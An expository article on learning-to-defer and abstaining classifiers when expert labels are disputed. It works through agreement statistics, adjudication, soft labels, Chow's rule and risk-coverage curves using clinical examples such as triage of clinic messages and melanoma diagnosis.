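# Learning to Defer When Experts Disagree About High-Stakes Cases

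## What does it mean for an AI system to defer?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning concerned with AI systems that can hand a case to a person instead of deciding it themselves. It matters most where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, suicide risk assessment, or rulings on harmful online content. Suppose five clinicians independently read a patient's message to a clinic, and three call it urgent while two call it not urgent. An AI system that sorts such messages can choose a category, give no answer, or pass the message to someone.

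The five clinicians form a panel, which is a group of experts who judge the same case independently. The category each expert assigns is a label. Three of the five chose "urgent", so its vote share is 0.6. A disputed case is one that qualified experts label differently, as they did this message.

An AI system abstains when it gives no answer on a case. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe an abstaining system as a classifier paired with a function that decides whether to release each prediction. Usually the system withholds any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold. This definition doesn't cover what happens to the case next. In their example of a bank that scores loan applications, a rejected application might go to a banker, or to a more complex model that uses costlier data. Whoever builds the workflow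 around the model has to choose where these cases go. If the clinic hasn't done so, the message sits in a queue, and the patient in effect gets the "not urgent" treatment that only two of the five clinicians would have chosen.

To defer is to pass a case to a particular person or system, the receiver, which then decides it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, distinguish this from abstention, which is studied without assuming an expert downstream. Developers can score an abstaining system on the cases it keeps, but for a deferring system they must also count the receiver's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimise the sum of the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. Whether the system should send the message to a nurse thus depends on how likely the nurse is to judge it correctly.

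To escalate is to defer to someone with more authority, expertise or time than the usual receiver. Humans do something similar in British breast screening, where two readers interpret each mammogram and an arbitration process can bring in a third opinion (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022). In the clinic, the system might defer most doubtful messages to the nurse on duty and escalate a few to a senior psychiatrist.

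### The parts of a deferral system

Every deferral system has a classifier, a rule for handing messages over, and a receiver. The classifier assigns each message a category, normally with a confidence score.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways to attach a rejector, the technical literature's term for the rule that hands cases over: a filter that screens cases before the classifier sees them, a rule that works from the classifier's output, and a single model in which "reject" is one more possible answer. A filter fits any existing classifier, but it has no information about where that classifier goes wrong, so in practice it mostly catches cases unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection. The other ground for rejecting a case is ambiguity, where the classifier cannot recover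 the relation between the case and its label. This can happen because the model is too crude, or because the same features go with different labels, in which case more training data will not help. The disputed message is ambiguous in this last sense, since more messages like it would still come with both labels.

Dvijotham and colleagues built CoDoC, a system in which a diagnostic AI can defer to clinicians. The AI, which the hospital cannot modify, gives an X-ray image a confidence score. A small second model uses that score either to accept the AI's reading or to send the image through the ordinary clinical workflow. On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two human readers with arbitration, while detecting as many cancers and cutting the clinicians' workload by 66%.

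The receiver of a deferred case tends to get the least attention. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who has information the classifier lacks, such as a clinician who can open the patient's record or make a phone call. Receivers' performance also varies from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly clear) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

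### Where labels come from

Developers need a label to treat as correct when they train or test such a system. This label is the gold standard, which medical writers often call the reference standard. Labels described this way vary widely in quality.

The most reliable labels come from later outcomes or laboratory tests. For the British mammograms, Dvijotham and colleagues followed 25,856 women for 39 months, and biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them. For tuberculosis, they used a laboratory assay. Neither label depends on the readers' judgment, so a reader can be proved wrong. But in one of their American datasets, most patients were never tested. An examination was labeled as cancer if a biopsy was positive within 120 days, and 13,780 of the 14,148 examinations were labeled "no cancer" because the patients had no biopsy at all.

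A later outcome would be even harder to use to judge whether the clinic's message was urgent. A clinician who calls the message urgent also sends help, which may prevent the harm. If the patient is unharmed a month later, the message may have been a false alarm or the help may have worked.

When no outcome or test can supply a suitable label, developers turn to experts. The cheapest label is one expert's opinion. A panel's majority vote is more consistent, but less so than it might seem when the panel is small and divided. If 60% of all qualified clinicians would call the message urgent, a random panel of five would still return a majority for "not urgent" about 32% of the time, so the label on a three-to-two case depends a good deal on which clinicians happen to be on the panel.

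Adjudication settles a disagreement by discussion or by a further expert's ruling. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, a trial protocol for AI-assisted fracture diagnosis, two experienced radiologists independently annotate 500 X-rays. A senior colleague rules on their disagreements, and any that remain go to a consensus meeting. In *Beyond Cancer Detection*, a study of breast imaging, five radiologists separately rated breast density and the uptake of contrast dye, then settled their differences by consensus. The agreed ratings, which do not record the original disagreements, became the "ground truth" for training and testing the model.

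Adjudicated labels have the advantage of being easier to reproduce. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online. The panels' majority votes agreed with each other better than single readers did on all six findings, and discussion further improved reproducibility on some. But this comparison is between panels, and two panels with the same training can agree and both be mistaken.

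A vote or an adjudicated label can be checked against the opinions of more experts, but only an outcome or a test can check it against the facts of the case. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) draws a related distinction and recommends that developers who compare a system with something short of a reference standard report "agreement" rather than "accuracy". The recommendation is sensible but leaves a gap, because the opinion and practice of the medical, laboratory and regulatory community determine what counts as a reference standard.

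### Measuring agreement

If labels rest on opinion, it matters how far the opinions agree, and the raw percentage can mislead. Two clinicians who tossed coins would agree on half of all messages. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical example in which obstetricians classify 20 traces of fetal heart rate. Two of them, A and C, give these results:

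| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 17 traces of 20, or 0.85. To find what chance alone would give, keep each obstetrician's own rate of saying "abnormal" (0.30 for A, 0.45 for C) and imagine that each applies it blindly. Both would say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and both "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, which together make 0.52. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the pair achieves:

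κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kappa can be low despite high overall agreement when one category is rare, as high-stakes categories often are. Suppose two clinicians read the same 20 messages and each marks one urgent, but not the same one. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90%, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. This low figure fairly describes how well they agree on urgency, but not how often they agree overall.

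For a panel, the usual method averages agreement over pairs of raters. When the five clinicians split three to two on the message, only four of the ten pairs agree. In the obstetric example, all five raters reach a kappa of 0.45. Leaving out obstetrician E, who called 12 of the 20 traces abnormal, raises it to 0.75. One unusual rater can account for much of a low kappa, and kappa doesn't show whether that rater is less careful than the others or more careful.

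The intraclass correlation (ICC) is better suited to scores on a scale. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters or error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score AI replies to mental health messages and found an overall ICC of 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from real differences between the replies. The same raters will get a lower ICC when the cases are all alike.

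The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can measure either consistency or absolute agreement. If one clinician scores three messages 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, they rank the messages identically but never give the same score. The ICC for consistency is 1, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat such a gap as a sign of systematic bias between raters. This bias matters for a deferral system because a fixed cut-off for "urgent" would send different patients to the front of the queue depending on who scored their messages.

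Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is designed for any number of raters, for data with missing ratings, and for either categories or scales (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate twelve items, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values, which count as smaller disagreements on a numerical scale.

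A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. Krippendorff attributes such values to systematic disagreement or to sampling error. A difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one clinician marks ten messages urgent and another marks none of them urgent, alpha is −0.9, because it calculates chance agreement from the pooled ratings. Cohen's kappa, which uses each rater's own distribution of ratings, is exactly 0 for the same data. A similar pattern appears in Jafari and colleagues' data on how clearly a reply stated the AI's limits. Alpha for that item was −0.203 although the ICC was slightly positive at 0.087, and one psychiatrist had given 92% of the replies a score of 2.

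Alpha can also be negative when raters hardly disagree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed how far chatbots recognised a user's growing delusions. Alpha fell below zero for four models that never left the lowest stage, and these were the models on which the raters agreed most. When ratings barely vary, a few stray scores are enough to make alpha negative. A negative alpha is therefore a reason to check the ratings, but it doesn't by itself show that experts hold opposed views.

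### When "right" is an expert opinion

Methods for learning to defer pass a case to a person if the person is more likely than the classifier to be right. In Mou and colleagues' notation, *y* is the true label and *m* is an expert's prediction, which may be wrong. For breast cancer the two are separate, since *y* comes from biopsies and follow-up and *m* comes from a radiologist looking at an image.

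For the clinic's message, *y* is the answer given by three of five clinicians, and *m* is the answer given by a sixth. If the sixth agrees with the minority, the training data record a human error, even though the six clinicians are now split three to three. There is no better laboratory test to use instead. Jafari and colleagues point out that evaluation in mental health has to rest on patients' own reports, observed behaviour and expert consensus, and that biological measures serve mainly to rule out other explanations.

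The comparison can also favour the machine. Suppose again that 60% of a profession would call the message urgent, and that the gold standard is the majority vote of a panel of five. A classifier that answers "urgent" will match that label 68% of the time, while a sixth clinician from the same profession, reading only the message, will match it 54% of the time. By the usual rule the system should keep the case, even though nobody has shown that it detects urgency better than the clinicians do, only that it better predicts how a panel will vote. A receiver who telephones the patient may well reach a sounder decision, but in the training data the call would count as an improvement only if it moved the receiver towards the majority view of a panel that hadn't spoken to the patient.

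## How much do experts disagree, and why?

A panel's vote is a reasonable gold standard when its members rarely disagree, but in mental health they often do. Jafari and colleagues have studied these disagreements in unusual detail. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models each wrote 90 replies. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scoring scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where they differed. They then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each reply.

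The table gives the agreement on each factor and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
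| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues count an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and every factor's ICC is below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC only to between 0.223 and 0.556. The ICCs may be low partly because the replies are similar in quality, since most scores are in the upper half of the scale and similar cases lower the ICC. But that can't explain the gaps between the psychiatrists' average scores. On boundaries, the factor about the AI's limits, psychiatrist A's mean is 1.69 points above C's.

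In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed replies that were safe but limited. B cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure. C stressed cultural context and how little an AI knows about the person it is addressing. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, not measurement error.

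The boundaries scores support this only in part. C, the psychiatrist who gave 92% of the replies a 2, gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. This is a real difference of opinion, but the scoring guide probably enlarged it. Under the guide, a 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends care where needed. A reply with no disclaimer and a sensible referral fits neither description. C seems to have scored such replies by the disclaimer, and A by the referral. If the guide had scored the disclaimer and the referral separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed on what the replies contained and disagreed only about whether an AI must always state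 what it is.

The harm scores are harder to reconcile with the interviews. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C saw the most danger, which would fit a generally strict outlook. But in their published scoring guide, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least. Unless the psychiatrists used a different version of the guide, C was the strictest of the three on disclaimers and empathy and the most lenient on harm. A developer could not correct for that by adding a constant to all of C's scores.

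Only one expert holds each outlook, so researchers also can't yet separate the effect of an outlook from that expert's individual habits. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating. If several experts held each outlook, researchers could then check whether those who share one also give similar scores.

### Does disagreement peak where the stakes are highest?

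Jafari and colleagues also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the replies where safety mattered most. They measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from the average of the three psychiatrists' scores. It was 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for replies about ADHD, the lowest of the ten categories. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.024 to 0.256, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, although comparing with the lowest category tends to make a difference look large.

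The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations, where the deviation was 0.602, rather than those with suicidal thoughts. Deviations for hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and delusions were between 0.564 and 0.602, while those for the other six categories were between 0.461 and 0.495. The data better support the looser claim that these psychiatrists disagreed more about psychosis and suicide than about anything else. Disagreement did not rise steadily with the severity of the user's problem, since the deviation was 0.512 for mild cases, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.552 for severe ones.

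*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses at eleven academic centres. Two clinicians at the same centre interviewed each patient on separate occasions, and neither knew of any earlier diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues cite kappas from 0.20 to 0.78, but that range leaves out the three lowest, which include −0.004 for a proposed mixture of anxiety and depression in adults and −0.03 for non-suicidal self-injury.

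Agreement was much higher for ADHD (kappa 0.61) than for major depression (0.28), the same order as in Jafari and colleagues' data. But it was higher still for post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67) and major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia (0.78), and neither is a minor condition. The figure for self-injury deserves little weight because it comes from a single centre where only about 3% of patients had the diagnosis, and kappa is unreliable for rare categories. Agreement on other diagnoses also varied a good deal by centre. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at one centre and 0.27 at another.

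The standard for calling such figures good has also changed. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* that a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" in the DSM-5 trials, whereas in the 1970s the psychiatric researchers Spitzer and Fleiss accepted only values above 0.7.

Melanoma allows a better test of the link between disagreement and stakes, because it becomes more likely to spread as it grows thicker. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience examined slides of 792 suspicious lesions and independently classified each as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, a benign mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%.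 Kappa was 0.725 for invasive melanoma but 0.428 for non-invasive melanoma.

Among tumours whose final label was "invasive", the panel had failed to reach a majority on 34 of the 103 that were at most 1 mm thick, but on only 3 of the 96 thicker ones. The pathologists thus agreed most easily on the most dangerous tumours and disagreed more where early melanoma is hard to distinguish from similar lesions. The exact share of disputed thin tumours depends partly on the panel's most experienced member, who chose the label when there was no majority and diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others. The low kappa for non-invasive melanoma doesn't depend on these tie-breaks, and it also suggests that disagreement is concentrated at the border between categories.

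The same may well be true of messages to a clinic. Five clinicians would probably agree about a patient who writes that they have just taken an overdose. They are more likely to disagree about a patient who writes that their family would be better off without them. If so, experts often disagree about a high-stakes topic when many of its cases are borderline, and those cases need not include the most serious ones.

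### Four causes of disagreement

When clinicians split three to two on a message, any of four things may have happened, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What would reveal it | Would another opinion help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | A clinician skims past a sentence about saved-up pills | The same clinician rates the message again | Yes, if people slip independently |
| Missing information | The message doesn't mention whether the patient lives alone | Everyone sees the patient's record | Only if the new clinician can find out more |
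| A vague category | Nobody has decided whether "urgent" means today or this week | The clinic writes a clearer rubric | No, somebody has to define the category |
| Different values or tolerance of risk | The clinicians agree on the danger but not on how much of it justifies a call at night | Interviews about their reasons | It shows how common each view is, but not which to adopt |

Voting handles slips better than it handles any other cause of disagreement. If three clinicians each independently misread one message in ten, their majority will be wrong on only 2.8% of messages. Researchers can find out how common slips are by asking experts to judge the same case twice. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who saw the same biopsies again after six months. The pathologists repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive breast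 cancers and 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but only 53% of benign samples with atypia (abnormal-looking cells).

Inattention alone would be unlikely to affect atypia so much more than cancer. Many of the atypia samples must have been near the pathologist's own dividing line, so differences between a pathologist's first and second ratings reflect indecision as well as careless mistakes. Re-rating also provides a baseline, since experts who often disagree with themselves can't be expected to agree with each other. Jafari and colleagues lack this baseline because their psychiatrists scored each reply only once.

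Missing information could explain some of the low DSM-5 figures. Clinicians in those trials diagnosed patients from one interview, with little information from other sources, and *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* warns that a single interview may not yield a reliable diagnosis of major depression. The two clinicians may also have heard different things from the same patient. Boberg and colleagues removed that difference by giving written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Each doctor diagnosed one or two of nine cases, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed only about 55% of the time (alpha was 0.48), and experienced psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than junior doctors. Differences in the information they received can't explain those disagreements, although the written cases may have left out something every doctor needed.

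Extra information doesn't always reduce disagreement, either. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people whether a statement followed from a photograph's caption, and later asked the same five whether it followed from the photograph itself. Across 225 pairs of statement and photograph, disagreement fell on 63 and rose on 85. On another 27, all five agreed both times but changed their answer. The participants were not judging specialist cases, and the photograph replaced the caption instead of adding to it, so the results apply only loosely to medicine. Still, a phone call to the clinic's patient could turn up facts that the clinicians weigh differently, and five clinicians who agree about a message might all change their minds after the call.

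Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, a study of skin conditions in photographs. Annotation uncertainty is the kind that more or better-trained experts can reduce. Inherent uncertainty comes from the limits of what the experts can observe, so neither more experts nor adjudication will generally resolve it. A receiver who can examine the patient or order a test might resolve it, because either could provide new information. Stutz and colleagues add that the two kinds are hard to tell apart from disagreement alone, a problem that statistical models of rater error try to get around.

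Vague categories produce a different kind of disagreement, in which experts notice the same feature but draw opposite conclusions from it. In El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues' (2024) *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen breast pathologists examined ten difficult biopsies. When cells had lost their usual orientation, some took this as evidence of atypia and others as evidence against it. Another pathologist's opinion would not have settled how to interpret the feature.

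In psychiatry, the borders between diagnoses cause similar problems. Suppose one clinician diagnoses a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, an anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. They agree only on post-traumatic stress disorder. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* offers this as an explanation for the results in Houston, where kappa was 0.69 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.25 for major depression. An earlier edition of the manual avoided the problem with a strict ranking, under which a more serious diagnosis overrode a lesser one, but later editions dropped much of the ranking because it discarded useful clinical information.

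Experts can disagree despite a clear rule if some of them don't apply it. Boberg and colleagues surveyed doctors who use ICD-10, a diagnostic manual that gives schizophrenia precedence over obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD). Yet 41% of the doctors diagnosed OCD in a case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, and 37% diagnosed schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues argue that such patterns reflect different ways of interpreting a case rather than random error. That may be right, particularly as the survey did not tell doctors to work through the criteria. But under the manual's rule, the larger group was mistaken. A consistent pattern of disagreement therefore doesn't show that both sides have a defensible view, which weakens Jafari and colleagues' argument wherever it infers that disagreement is "principled" because it is "systematic".

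Differences in values and risk tolerance are the hardest cause to establish, because any disagreement left after accounting for the other three could still come from an unsuspected error. Interviews help, but people asked to explain their scores afterwards may give tidier reasons than they had at the time. Asking each clinician for a probability as well as a label would be a sharper test. If two clinicians both put the chance of serious harm tonight at 5%, but one calls anything above 2% urgent while the other waits for 10%, they agree about the patient but disagree about what the clinic should do. Rereading the message won't settle that disagreement, so someone responsible for the clinic has to choose a threshold.

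### Does adjudication correct errors or manufacture consensus?

Those who favour adjudication expect discussion to bring out what one expert missed. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians scored the severity of stigma in passages of text, then discussed the passages where their scores differed by more than a point and reached agreement on most of them. The discussions also revealed situations that the scoring guide did not cover, and the researchers updated it. For the few passages still in dispute, the researchers kept both scores and used the average.

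Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have resolved their psychiatrists' differences. The 90 minutes of joint practice hadn't produced agreement, and they fear that a longer session would produce conformity instead of better judgment. Psychiatrist A or C would have had to give up a considered position to agree on boundaries. They also argue that discussion can reveal a correct answer only if there is one. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." These objections are serious, but Jafari and colleagues did not test them. The psychiatrists discussed practice examples before scoring, but did not meet again as part of the study to discuss the replies they later disagreed about.

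El Sheikh and colleagues measured whether discussion changed pathologists' judgements about whether a biopsy showed a type of atypia or a harmless change in the cells. In the British screening programme, a woman with a harmless change returns to routine screening, while one with this type of atypia has a further procedure and usually a yearly mammogram for five years. The thirteen pathologists first judged the ten biopsies alone. After two online meetings, between nine and eleven of them judged each biopsy again.

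Average agreement between pairs rose from 64.1% to 77.2%, and the number of unanimous cases rose from two to four. The study's summary gives a rise in kappa from 0.22 to 0.6, but those two figures come from different statistics. Measured only by Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.6. With ten biopsies, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

According to the published vote counts, the majority also reversed on two biopsies. One vote went from 10–3 in favour of atypia to 6–3 against, so at least three pathologists must have changed their minds. The other went from 7–6 in favour to 6–3 against, but the four pathologists missing from the later vote could account for that whole reversal. Several biopsies remained in dispute, one of them with a 5–4 vote.

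None of this shows whether the second set of labels was more accurate. El Sheikh and colleagues selected all ten women because they had a benign result at the next procedure and a normal mammogram at the first follow-up, so those outcomes can't show which biopsies contained atypia. The meetings were still useful because they uncovered why the pathologists disagreed, which the final votes alone would not have shown. El Sheikh and colleagues now argue for a wider definition of atypia.

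The evidence so far suggests that each side is right about different causes of disagreement. Discussion can correct a slip and expose a vague definition. When experts differ over values, discussion may change who speaks up more than what anyone believes. Some study designs reduce that danger. In Duggan and colleagues' study, radiologists exchanged anonymous written comments, so nobody could defer to a comment because a senior colleague wrote it. Most studies adjudicate each case once and treat the result as final, but *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical errors in chatbot answers, had two adjudicators review a subset of the text to check whether they agreed.

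Adjudication can also conceal disagreement by removing cases. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), pairs of annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist ruled on their disagreements. The researchers excluded a question from the test if both annotators abstained or if the haematologist also abstained. The test therefore omits questions that the experts could not answer, which are among those a system might most need to hand over. However, the haematologist also sorted the disagreements by type, separating errors and omissions that would not alter a decision from conclusions that would lead to different treatment. Developers who keep such a record can still see, after adjudication, which disagreements would have affected a patient's treatment.

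### From noise to information

Machine learning has traditionally treated differing labels as noise to be removed by voting or data cleaning. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) describe challenges to this view in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement among annotators contains useful information. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski asked people to judge on a sliding scale whether one sentence follows from another, and argued that a model should predict the spread of judgments instead of a single answer. In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labels that are not a sign of error.

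On this view, a developer should keep the disagreement in the training data. Developers usually do this with a soft label, which replaces the single label with a distribution over the categories. The clinic's message would be labelled 0.6 "urgent" and 0.4 "not urgent", which records the judgments of the two dissenting clinicians. Jafari and colleagues also suggest labelling each score with the outlook of the expert who gave it. They want strong disagreement to trigger human review, but the value of this depends on whether review does the most good in disputed cases.

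Gruber and colleagues, who include Plank, object that much of this work now makes the opposite mistake and treats all variation as meaningful. Error and legitimate variation can occur together, even on the same case. They also point out that researchers reason in a circle when they take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use that subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Psychiatry is vulnerable to this circular reasoning because so many people already expect it to be subjective.

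Confidence is only of limited help in telling reasonable disagreement from mistakes. When Riedler and colleagues' participants split three to two over a caption, their average confidence was 4.67 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.39 when they were unanimous. People on both sides of a split were fairly sure. That would be expected if both readings were reasonable, but people can also be sure of a mistake.

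Asking experts for their reasons is more useful. Gruber and colleagues describe a method by Leon Weber-Genzel and others in which annotators explain each label, and a second round of judgments tests whether the labels and explanations are valid. At the clinic, one of the two clinicians who chose "not urgent" might reread the message, notice the sentence about the pills and switch to "urgent". The other might have read that sentence the first time and still think a call tomorrow is soon enough. The soft label for "urgent" would then rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 would reflect a considered opinion.

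## When should a system abstain if its labels are disputed?

The soft label for the clinic's message gives "urgent" a probability of 0.6. Whether a system should answer at that probability depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with giving no answer. Chow's rule turns this comparison into a probability threshold for answering, an idea Pugnana and colleagues trace to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

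Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs *d*.

1. If the system answers with a category whose probability is *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of that answer is 1 − *p*.
2. The cheapest answer is therefore the category with the largest probability, p_max, and its expected cost is 1 − p_max.
3. Abstaining costs *d* for certain. The system should abstain when *d* is less than 1 − p_max, which is the same as p_max < 1 − *d*.

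For the clinic's message, p_max is 0.6, so answering "urgent" has an expected loss of 0.4. If the loss from abstaining is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 and the system should abstain. If it is 0.45, the threshold is 0.55 and the system should answer. With two categories, the larger probability is at least 0.5, so a system should always answer if its loss from abstaining is 0.5 or more.

The penalty *d* has to account for the nurse's time, the delay to the patient and any mistake the nurse makes. Chow's rule in this form uses the same *d* for every message and penalizes a missed emergency no more than a false alarm, which would be unacceptable in a clinic.

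The rule also depends on which target the system is predicting, and disputed labels leave that undefined. If the target is the opinion of one clinician drawn at random from the panel, "urgent" is right with probability 0.6. If the target is the majority vote of a new panel of five, from a profession that splits 60 to 40, the probability is 0.68. If the target is the majority vote already on file, the probability is 1. With an abstention penalty of 0.35, the system should abstain under the random-clinician target and answer under either of the others, even though the message and the penalties are the same.

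### Coverage and selective risk

Few developers can assign a value to *d*. They more often work with coverage, the fraction of cases that the system decides itself, and selective risk, the average loss on those cases. If every error has a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the cases decided. A developer can require coverage of at least 80% and minimise the risk, or cap the risk at 2% and maximise the coverage. To reach 80% coverage, the developer ranks held-out cases by confidence and sets the threshold so that the lowest 20% fall below it.

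Methods differ in how they produce the confidence score. The most popular method uses the classifier's largest class probability, while others train a separate "abstain" output or average several classifiers. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found that none was clearly best.

The table lists five messages in order of a classifier's confidence, from highest to lowest. The last column shows the risk if both wrong answers had ranked last, which is the best possible order.

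| Messages decided | Confidence in the latest | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | wrong | 60% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | right | 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it summarises the curve, and lower is better. For a finite test set, this area is the average of the selective risks at each step. Here it is 0.197, compared with 0.130 for the best order.

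*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that the area is also a weighted average of the losses on individual cases, with weights that depend only on each case's confidence rank. Among five messages, a mistake on the most confident one has a weight of 2.28, about eleven times the weight of 0.20 for a mistake on the least confident one.

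### What disputed labels do to the curve

All of this takes for granted that an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose instead that a panel of five has labelled 100 messages, agreeing unanimously on 80 and splitting three to two on 20. Score the system against one expert drawn at random for each message. The best it can do on a split message is to give the majority's answer, which matches the drawn expert 60% of the time. Its agreement with the experts therefore cannot exceed

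(80 × 1 + 20 × 0.6) / 100 = 92%.

The same answers score 100% against the majority label. If the system abstains on the 20 split messages, it answers 80% of the messages and scores 100% on them under either method.

The choice of target decides whether abstention appears useful. If the target is the majority label, a system that matches every majority vote has zero risk at every coverage, so its developer has no reason to let it abstain. If the target is the label of a randomly drawn expert, the risk falls from 8% to zero as the system abstains on the split messages. Those 20 abstentions prevent eight expected disagreements, so they are worthwhile if the penalty for each is less than 0.4 times the penalty for a disagreement, as Chow's rule also implies.

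The perfect score at 80% coverage holds only for members of the panel. If 90% of a profession would call a message urgent, five members drawn at random will all call it urgent 59% of the time. Some of the 80 "unanimous" messages would therefore probably divide a larger panel.

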